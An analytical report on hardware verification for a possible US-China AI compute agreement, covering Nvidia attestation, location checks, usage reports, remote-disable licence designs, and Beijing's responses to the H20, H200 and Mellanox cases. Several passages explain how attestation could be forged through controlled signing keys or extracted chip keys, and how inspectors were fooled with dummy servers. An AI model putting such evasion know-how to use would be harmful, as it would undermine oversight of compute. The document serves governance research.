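# Could Beijing Accept American-Made Hardware for Verifying AI Agreements?

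## What hardware verification would check, and why the maker's nationality matters

Hardware verification means using computer chips, or devices attached to them, to check whether a party to an artificial intelligence (AI) agreement is keeping its terms. Researchers have proposed it mainly for agreements between rival states that would limit the building and use of the largest AI models. The United States and China have no such agreement. If they wanted one, each would need a way to check what the other did with its AI chips.

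The leading designer of those chips is Nvidia, an American company. Some proposals would use a vendor-built mechanism, a feature the seller designs into the chip to report on its use. Chips in a Chinese data centre would then report on their Chinese owner, and the company that made them would be subject to American law. Beijing is already wary. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which are hidden ways for someone other than the owner to read from, control or disable it.

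### What a check would have to show

Chips are a more practical target for an agreement than data or algorithms, which copy easily and take up little space, or electricity, which has many other uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring chips: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and inspectors can express computing as a number of operations. The supply chain is also narrow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules on them could leave almost all other computing unaffected.

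*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed breakdown of the task. It calls the state or company whose computing is examined the prover, and the party examining it the verifier. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, each government would be both. The paper covers large-scale computing, defined as what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The prover declares which large clusters of chips it has and what it has used them for, and the verifier must then establish two things.

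Verification would check two things. The first is that declared computing matches its description and follows the rules. A prover might say that a cluster spent March serving an approved chatbot when it had in fact trained a new model, or it might describe its work accurately and hope that nobody notices a missing approval. The second is that no undeclared computing took place, whether on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a building unknown to the verifier. A prover that wants to cheat will choose the easiest way to do so, so Baker and colleagues treat a regime as roughly as strong as its weakest check.

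Signed reports from declared chips would not reveal chips in a hidden building. Chips that could not run without permission would help, which is one reason proposals for verifying how chips are used can turn into proposals for disabling them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other parts of verification do, as dangerous models come to need less computing power. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

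### Six layers, one of them in the maker's hands

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. They think any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would provide redundancy. Some layers depend on the chip's maker much more than others.

| Layer | How it works | Dependence on the chip's maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip features | Security functions inside the AI chip record and sign what it has run | Complete: the maker designs the functions and normally approves the software that controls them |
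| Network taps | Separate devices copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips or servers, for comparison with the declared work | Slight: taps can go onto existing equipment, though the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power draw and similar signals, while other chips re-run samples of the declared work | None for the meters, but the verifier must trust the chips that do the re-running |
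| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | None |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | None |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | None |

On-chip features depend wholly on the chip's maker, but they also provide the most information because they have direct access to the code and data in use. With a power meter, the verifier has to infer these from outside. The drawback of on-chip features is that the same chip does the work and reports on it. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but their usefulness depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are.

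### How a chip vouches for itself

The basic on-chip tool is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement that a chip produces about its identity, its software or what it has run. Nvidia sells it as part of confidential computing, a feature that lets a customer rent a chip in someone else's data centre without exposing data to the operator. Much of the design is secret, but in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how it works on the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its drivers and comparing them with patents and public documents.

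The process starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses in each chip and certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. A chain of further certificates backs that one, ending in Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. If the component that holds the fused key, known as the root of trust, is unsound, none of the chip's later reports can be relied on. Nvidia's documentation for its network switch trays describes a root certificate authority run as a service, a second level at headquarters and a third at each manufacturing facility. Anyone who controlled such signing keys could certify a key that isn't in any chip, and a computer holding that key could issue flawless reports about computing that never happened. Anyone who kept a copy of a chip's fused key during manufacture could forge reports in that chip's name.

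When the chip starts, it loads its controlling software (firmware) in stages and checks Nvidia's signature along the way. It takes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes, and combines the fused secret with these measurements to derive a second key for signing reports. This process can detect that an owner has swapped the firmware. But a hash doesn't show that software is harmless, so firmware with a hidden function would pass every check if Nvidia had signed it, willingly or under a government's order. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chosen verifier, rather than the vendor, might approve the software, though the underlying circuits would still be the vendor's.

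On request, the chip sends a report of 64 measurement records, signed with the second key. Falsifying the report at this point requires firmware or circuitry inside the chip that signs false values. The signature would be genuine, so the recipient would see nothing wrong.

The recipient then checks the chain of certificates. Its software uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, so that a corrupted driver cannot substitute a false one, and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Each query gives Nvidia a little information about who is checking what, and a revocation would make even a sound chip fail the check. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chip releases the session keys for confidential computing only after the chain validates. Nvidia could therefore probably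 lock an owner out of the protected mode by revoking a certificate, although this alone would not stop ordinary computing.

In the last step, the recipient downloads Nvidia's list of approved hashes for that version of the software and compares the report with it, so the reference values come from the same company as the chip. A buyer also cannot readily bring in another authority. Nvidia supports only its own attestation certificates for the external root-of-trust component in some of its systems (Nvidia, 2026).

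The design gives these powers to whoever controls Nvidia's keys and firmware, though none of this is evidence that Nvidia has forged or leaked anything. A bank renting chips from a cloud provider can tolerate them because Nvidia is a third party to the rental, and Nvidia can fairly advertise attestation as "independent confirmation". But Nvidia is an American company, so it would hardly be a third party to an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

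Current attestation also covers less than an agreement would need. It verifies the chip's identity and the system software loaded on it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that it does not show where the machine is. A full, tamper-resistant record of every model the chip has trained is still only a proposal.

### Distrust in both directions

Suppose the chips are in China and the United States is the verifier. Washington fears a forged report, because the owner has physical control of the chips for years and can call on state laboratories. Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to withstand someone who opens the package and probes the circuits. Beijing fears that the verification mechanism itself might extract model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training data, or let Washington stop or slow the chips from a distance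 (remote disablement). Ansari concludes that many states would find such a concentration of power unacceptable, and that better engineering alone will not remove the objection.

The maker's nationality causes a different problem when the chips are in American data centres and China is the verifier. Beijing would have to believe reports about American companies that relied on another American company's certificates. It could not tell from the reports alone whether Washington had ordered that company to sign false certificates. So if both countries relied on Nvidia's attestation, China would have reason to fear spying as a prover and forgery as a verifier. America's main worry would be tampering by the chips' Chinese owners.

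Some researchers take this as a reason to abandon the vendor-built mechanism. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government acts together with all its companies to hide violations or steal secrets. He thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. He proposes that each side use processors it trusts, and that these processors check each other's results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) follows the same principle. It cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

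Baker and colleagues are less categorical. They think security features in AI chips could become trustworthy over a longer period if designs were extensively disclosed and the hardware was physically checked, but that this might mean replacing millions of chips already in use. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

An agreement may not need perfect security. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography, under which a party that wants to stay undetected will not cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. This reasoning helps with a prover who might tamper, but it is less reassuring to a host worried about shutdown, since a government that used a kill switch in a crisis might not care who noticed.

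### Four tests for a mechanism

The fears on both sides translate into four tests that a mechanism would have to pass.

1. It cannot disable. The mechanism reports, and has no means, open or hidden, of stopping or slowing the chip. A licence that the chip must renew in order to keep working fails this test.
2. It reveals little. The verifier learns whether the prover has kept the rules, ideally as a bare pass or fail, and next to nothing about models, data or customers.
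3. The host can inspect it. The country where the device sits can examine the design and the software, and can take samples of the hardware apart.
4. It binds both sides. Equivalent checks apply to American and Chinese computing, and neither government has to rely on keys that the other controls.

Nvidia's existing attestation reveals fairly little, because a report consists mostly of hashes and version information. But the system is hard to inspect. Even with confidential computing switched on, Gu and colleagues found 1,042 fields in the H100's control registers that returned values to the host machine, and no public document explains what they all do. Attestation also fails to bind both sides while every chain of certificates ends at an American company. It only reports on the hardware, but because certificates can be revoked and the firmware is closed, a host can't rule out that its hardware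 could be disabled.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Physical inspection of data centres is deployable now. Software-based location verification, which estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signed message, is near-term, as is attestation that builds on existing commercial features. Attestation that can withstand a hostile state that has the chip still requires research and development, as do on-chip counting of operations and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed open design in which a secure processor beside the AI chip checks or enforces agreed rules, also requires it. Ansari gives a timeline of six to eight years or more for the mechanisms that matter most to a treaty, about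 half of it for new chips to spread widely enough.

These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and parts of it go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Ansari considered it a central limitation that confidential computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described encrypted links between chips in a multi-chip system. The limitation is now smaller but remains, because frontier training runs use far more chips than that system.

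*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, gives a more hopeful timetable, saying that verification of data-centre AI could be possible within a few years of serious effort. Much of the difference is probably because the Oxford scheme would add narrow-purpose devices to data centres and build one data centre that both sides had verified, whereas Ansari's longest timelines are for features inside new generations of chips.

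The tools closest to use come from export enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that the American authorities, exporters or auditors could put in place within about a year. It rates both on-site inspection and location checks based on response times as highly effective, but classes inspection as established and invasive, and the location checks as novel and not invasive. Inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. The paper suggests that such methods could later help monitor international agreements, but for now they help one government check its own exports, and so do not bind both sides.

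*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two cruder options for governments that trust none of the monitoring. A government could let its rival see every workload in full, or it could switch its chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off without trusting whoever made them, but the owner loses everything the chips would have earned.

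## What Beijing has refused and what it has accepted from American technology firms

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over what it called vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, but Washington still blocked its sale to China that April, then reversed the decision in July, about two weeks before the summons. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law. The likely fines were trivial, at most 500,000 yuan for a company. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which can shut a supplier out of government agencies and state-owned enterprises.

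The regulator published no technical finding about the H20. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the official case in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and a disclosure by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. This evidence suggests that Nvidia could build such functions and that some American politicians wanted it to, but it does not show that the H20 contains any.

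Two members of Congress had indeed introduced a bill to require location checks on exported chips, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended using location verification to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". Geopolitechs considered it novel that the regulator was reacting to measures that Washington was still only discussing. An American proposal to put checks inside chips can therefore damage trust in chips that have no such checks, and a treaty mechanism built on the same technology would face the same distrust.

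In a statement quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them". That may well be true, but a foreign regulator cannot confirm it while the firmware is closed.

### Tracking, shutdown and data access

Chinese officials and commentators tend to combine three complaints. These need to be considered separately because a treaty mechanism could resolve one but not another.

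Tracking is the complaint best supported by American evidence. In *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (2025), a Xinhua commentary, Zeng wrote that Washington had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that it thought likely to be diverted to China. In one case from 2024, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips carried large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Zeng called this the instinct of a "surveillance empire". But Durdu, in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, took the same trackers as proof that Washington could enforce its export rules without building surveillance into the chip itself. She accepted that the bill's aim of deterring smuggling to strategic competitors was rooted in legitimate security concerns, and asked for "transparent,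 and privacy-respecting solutions".

Under a treaty, China would already have told the verifier where its large clusters were, so confirming that a chip was at one of those sites would reveal little. But if every Nvidia chip in China could answer a location query, the answers might help Washington find military or intelligence facilities that no agreement covered.

The complaint about shutdown is simpler and harder to satisfy. The regulator listed "remote shutdown" beside tracking, and Zeng objected to a power to disable chips "without user consent". He could quote Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, who had compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Neither Zeng nor Durdu suggests any terms on which a remote off switch would be tolerable. Beijing and Nvidia both disagree with some members of Congress on this point, which makes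 a ban on remote disablement one of the easier demands to imagine China making.

Beijing raised concerns about data access mainly in a more general warning. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, posted a notice about foreign chips, devices and software that did not single out Nvidia. It warned that manufacturers might have built in backdoors that let them switch on cameras and microphones or make a device collect chosen data and send it back. The Cyberspace Administration cited the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as grounds for the summons, but the two technologies it named were tracking and shutdown.

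This last complaint would be the most awkward for any verifier, since a check has to send some information out of the data centre. But the ministry distinguished between users, suggesting domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential positions, and more ordinary precautions such as updates, log checks and monitoring of abnormal traffic to reduce the remaining risk. The advice to monitor traffic suggests that the ministry had not concluded that every foreign device must be removed.

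All of these objections are to a unilateral American measure designed to keep chips away from China, not to a reciprocal agreement. The two commentaries are also weaker evidence than the regulator's statement, because both were published in English for foreign readers and CGTN noted that Durdu's views were her own.

### What Chinese companies could buy

Beijing discouraged the H20 without openly banning it. According to Durdu, the authorities called in ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and other companies to explain why they relied on the chip. Media outlets affiliated with the regulator described it as unsafe, technologically inferior and bad for the environment, and recommended keeping it out of government and other sensitive work.

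In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for a 25 percent cut of each sale. The H200 had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, but Beijing would not let the chips in. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether any imports would be allowed.

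Beijing then partly relented. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips if they stated how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), in The Straits Times. The total might stay below 200,000, less than half of what a single very large data centre can use. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, according to the Financial Times, cited by Tom's Hardware in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Financial Times also reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had to approve each purchase, and that regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, steering them towards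 Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Accounts of the following months conflict. In late August, Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre sales in China. Three weeks later, Stan wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. But in November, Nvidia told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in its third quarter. The Hopper generation includes the H200, and at roughly $30,000 a chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips. Nvidia's sales figure is the best evidence available, and it means any blockade in September was at most partial.

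Nvidia then stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress, by then interim chief executive, left those sales out of the company's forecast, as the Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The announcement came during the 11 days in November when Jensen Huang was out of his job as chief executive, and the company's new chair spoke of national security changing its market. The latest interruption therefore came from the American seller, after a quarter in which Beijing had let in more American AI chips than at any time since the licences began.

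In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX Pro 5500 chips they planned to buy. Nvidia makes the chip for high-end professional computers. AsiaOne, in *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), relayed the request as a signal that the ministry might permit some purchases.

### Fear of backdoors, or protection for Chinese chipmakers

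According to Bloomberg's report on the July decision, Beijing was reluctant because a flood of American processors would set back the domestic chip industry and because the processors might be a cybersecurity risk. Both reasons are plausible, but they would lead to different patterns of approvals and rules. If fear of backdoors was decisive, Beijing should have approved chips after some technical reassurance and set the tightest rules for the most sensitive users. If it mainly wanted to protect its chipmakers, approvals should have risen and fallen with the shortage of computing, regardless of what anyone had learned about the chips.

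The change of policy in July fits a motive of protecting domestic chipmakers better than a security motive. Two people familiar with the decision told The Information that the authorities acted because of soaring demand for AI processors, and neither that account nor the Financial Times's mentions an inspection or a change to the hardware. The H20 and the H200 also come from the same company and the same generation of chips, so if the H20's firmware was a danger in 2025, it is hard to see why the H200's was safer a year later. The H200 was, however, far more useful. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (2026), by Feng, said the purchases would temporarily relieve a training bottleneck and that self-sufficiency was still the goal.

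The agencies involved also suggest that concerns other than backdoors shaped Beijing's decisions. The planning agency approved H200 purchases, and the industry ministry asked about the RTX Pro 5500. Accounts of both decisions don't mention the cyberspace regulator, which had raised the alarm about backdoors. The complaints about the H20's performance and energy use were also unrelated to backdoors.

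But some of the record is hard to explain without a security motive. The advice against the H20 was strongest for government and sensitive work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. Beijing had treated Micron, an American memory chip maker, similarly. The regulator began reviewing the company on 31 March 2023 and failed it on 21 May, citing the security of critical infrastructure. Some operators of that infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. If Beijing only wanted to win customers for Chinese chipmakers, it would have less reason to treat buyers differently based on how sensitive their work is.

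Quotas are harder to interpret because they both leave room for domestic suppliers and cap how much computing a foreign government could switch off at once. They do little to prevent data theft, since a lab can train its most valuable model on a modest number of compromised chips. Sending chips to Hong Kong does little to prevent it either, because Chinese companies would still run their models and process their data on the hardware.

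Chinese companies already do this on a much larger scale in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to the region, and those machines served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. These companies evidently thought access to the chips was worth whatever risk they saw. Beijing's view is less clear, because it has less control over what happens abroad and a shutdown in Malaysia would not affect a Chinese ministry.

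Beijing's wish to protect domestic chipmakers seems to explain how many American chips it lets in, while fear of backdoors better explains which users it wants to keep from using them. The two motives reinforce each other, since a government that expects to be cut off has reason to fund its own supply. Bargaining probably played some part too. Before the summons, two members of Trump's cabinet had publicly belittled the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China. Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply, and the Ministry of Commerce denied having asked for the ban to be lifted.

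If Beijing's main worry is backdoors, a better design could persuade it to accept American hardware for verifying a treaty. A mechanism that China could inspect, that could not disable chips, and that left no signing key in American hands would have a real chance. A chip shortage alone would not make Beijing accept a worse one. If its main concern is domestic industry, improving a vendor-built mechanism would help much less. Beijing might tolerate a fairly intrusive check on a limited stock of imported chips, yet reject an agreement that treated only Nvidia hardware as verifiable, because Chinese labs would then have to keep buying it. It would probably be more open to devices that work with any maker's chips. China's shortage of computing power would also give Washington some leverage, but only until Chinese supply caught up.

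### Terms on which Beijing has said yes

China has let American technology in on conditions before, including in a case involving Nvidia. In April 2020, China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking firm, for about $7 billion, with seven conditions. Mellanox's technology lets thousands of processors work together, and it helped make Nvidia dominant in data centres. The regulator published five of the conditions, which covered bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026), from EconoTimes. These conditions bound Nvidia and Mellanox separately as well as the combined company, and required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers.

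These terms addressed a commercial worry that an American company might use its control of important equipment to pressure Chinese buyers or cut them off. Beijing fears a kill switch partly because it could also cut them off. In 2020 it dealt with the risk of a cutoff by extracting promises about supply from the vendor. But the vendor can't keep such promises when American export law forbids the sale, as Beijing saw in April 2025, when Washington stopped exports of the H20 to China.

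Both governments set conditions on H200 sales to China. Washington required a licence, a share of the revenue and an adequate supply of chips in the United States, while Beijing required a stated need and individual approval. Chinese companies may also have influenced the American terms. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the American official in charge of export controls sent his draft national security conditions for the sales to Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, in early 2026. The committee says Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits, and presented their position to American agencies on a call the official had asked him to join.

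This account comes from the committee's Republican majority, which was summarising closed-door testimony, so it may leave out context that would make Nvidia look better. Still, it describes large Chinese companies reading American security conditions and proposing changes instead of refusing them outright, and a treaty would need that kind of exchange. The committee put the episode under a heading about "Chinese Military Companies" helping to write American rules. Negotiators who let China amend the design of a verification mechanism, as they would almost certainly have to, could expect the same accusation.

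Across these cases Beijing kept the power to decide who could buy. It approved H200 orders one at a time, and after the Micron review it barred the most sensitive users from buying while letting others decide for themselves. In the Mellanox case it imposed lasting obligations on the company. Beijing has tolerated American hardware when it could limit its exposure and change course later.

### From a purchase to a treaty

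One can reasonably argue that Beijing's acceptance of American chips for commercial use extends to verification. Every H200 that ByteDance and Tencent received came with Nvidia's closed firmware and keys. If those chips could leak data or stop on command, Beijing had already accepted that risk, and a feature that only reported on a chip's use would add a smaller one. By this reasoning, China would object much more to new powers, especially the power to disable chips, than to the chips' American origin.

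However, a treaty would remove several conditions that made the purchases tolerable. A company can run an ordinary chatbot on its H200s and keep sensitive work on Chinese hardware, but an agreement on frontier AI would cover the largest clusters and perhaps the most strategic work done on them. A company that grows suspicious of its Nvidia chips can also unplug them and lose only money, whereas a government that unplugs a verification mechanism may have broken the agreement. Finally, a treaty would require some data to reach the American government, which would be a scandal in an ordinary sale.

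The benefits would also differ. Beijing let the H200 in because its labs needed computing power, whereas a verification mechanism would give it assurance about American labs, which Nvidia's signature alone can hardly provide. The purchasing record is therefore decent evidence that Beijing can tolerate American chips in commercial data centres. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would trust reports from those chips, and no evidence that it would let those reports settle a dispute with Washington.

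### Older suspicions, and American distrust of Nvidia

Both governments had grounds to suspect each other's technology well before the H20. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment in transit, fitting it with implants and sending it on to the buyer. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had rigged the devices it sold to governments. On the American side, a congressional committee warned in 2012 against using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the Federal Communications Commission designated both as national security threats in 2020. More recently, American investigators have warned about cellular modems on Chinese-made port cranes and undocumented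 communication devices in Chinese-made power inverters. Officials in either country can cite these cases as reasons to distrust the other's chips, even without evidence about the particular chip.

By late 2026 many in Washington did not trust Nvidia either. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the centre of smuggling allegations. American reports linked her to Chinese intelligence, but Beijing denied that she was a spy. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle sensitive technology without perpetual oversight. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript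 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

In a closed interview, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Fifty chips are far too few to train a frontier model, and a company may have innocent reasons for losing track of them. But an American verifier relying on Nvidia would want to know how many unaccounted-for chips would make the company suspect smuggling.

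The 2020 Mellanox approval has also become a political problem again. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said on 2 December that Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. In the committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), he described it as a promise made to secure the acquisition, under which critical technology would not be brought to the United States. He did not say which technology it covered or whether it still applied. Reuters could not establish whether the promise he described was one of the regulator's two confidential conditions (*Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval*, 2026).

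Huang confirmed that there was an agreement but disputed the description. He told the Senate that it was "non-public" and that Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, where its staff has since grown from 2,500 to about 7,000. Shalev (2026) pointed out in *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* that Huang never said what the agreement required. On 7 December, CBS News (2026) reported from Chinese corporate and government filings that the deal had helped state-controlled companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. It also reported that Nvidia took more than three years to tell its investors about the agreement.

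A promise to keep engineers in Israel would be a fairly ordinary concession for a merger. An undertaking that helped state-controlled buyers avoid export controls would be much more serious, and the public evidence does not yet settle which it was. Either way, the secrecy is damaging for verification, because the company whose signatures a verifier would rely on had given undertakings to one of the two governments without the other's knowledge. Nobody has suggested that the undertakings involved keys or firmware, but an American verifier would now have to ask whether they did.

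The same events could worry Beijing for its own reasons. Nvidia's board said it had taken input from senior levels of the American government before bringing Huang back, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Huang told senators that Trump had telephoned him twice while he was out of office and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. To a Chinese regulator already worried about remote shutdown, Nvidia looks like a company whose leadership depends on the White House. In Congress, Moolenaar and others accuse Nvidia of serving Beijing. An agreement that left the signing keys with the company would have to overcome both suspicions.

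## Separating a report on chip use from the power to switch chips off

A ban on remote shutdown would probably be among China's first requests in any negotiation over chips. In principle it is easy to grant, because a chip can measure its own use without including a way to stop it remotely. But Nvidia controls both functions on its current chips. It signs the firmware that produces the reports, and the chips would also load Nvidia-signed firmware that slowed them down.

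How much this matters depends on the design. A chip keeps running if a location check or usage report goes unanswered, but an operating licence stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission.

### Delay-based location checks

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. The owner cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time. A different device closer to the server cannot answer for the chip either, as long as the key has never left the chip.

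Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 100 km to the radius. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, and widen the circle to 1,500 km.

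This is useful against smuggling. Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia and times their replies from Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out the mainland even on the cautious assumption. A smuggler who had moved the chips to Guangdong would have to extract their keys and put the keys in a device near Singapore, or else keep the chips offline. If the chips were offline, the exporter would get no reply. That is a good reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because a broken chip doesn't reply either.

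The same measurement is much less useful for verifying a treaty. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Beijing includes Seoul. Placing a chip within 20 km of a server would require it to sign and return its reply within 0.2 milliseconds. Location checks could help show that declared chips had not moved to a hidden building. But even an exact location would not show whether the owner had described the chips' work truthfully, because a chip signs the random number in the same way whether it is idle, serving an approved chatbot or training a forbidden model.

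### Signed usage reports

A usage report is meant to fill that gap. The chip would keep a running record, such as a count of its operations or a hash of the program it was executing. The verifier would send a random number, and the chip would sign the number and the record together, so that the host could not pass off last month's report as today's. The host would forward the signed report over its own network, and the verifier would compare it with what the host had declared. Most of this record-keeping is still a proposal.

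None of these steps stops the chip. If the host withholds a report, the verifier learns that it is missing and the two governments have a dispute, but the data centre keeps running. The host can also hold each message long enough to examine it. For Beijing, this is much better than having to ask permission to keep its chips running.

### Operating licences

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for a chip that does have to ask permission. He would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block would control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work independently of the others:

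1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it refuses to perform its operation.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
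5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops again.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Petrie supposes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, which would take about 3.65 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶. In the main design the blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret to steal. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

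Petrie's design switches chips off when they stop receiving a signal, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in an unknown place. This gives it a major advantage over location checks and usage reports, since smuggled chips and chips in a secret data centre would stop by themselves.

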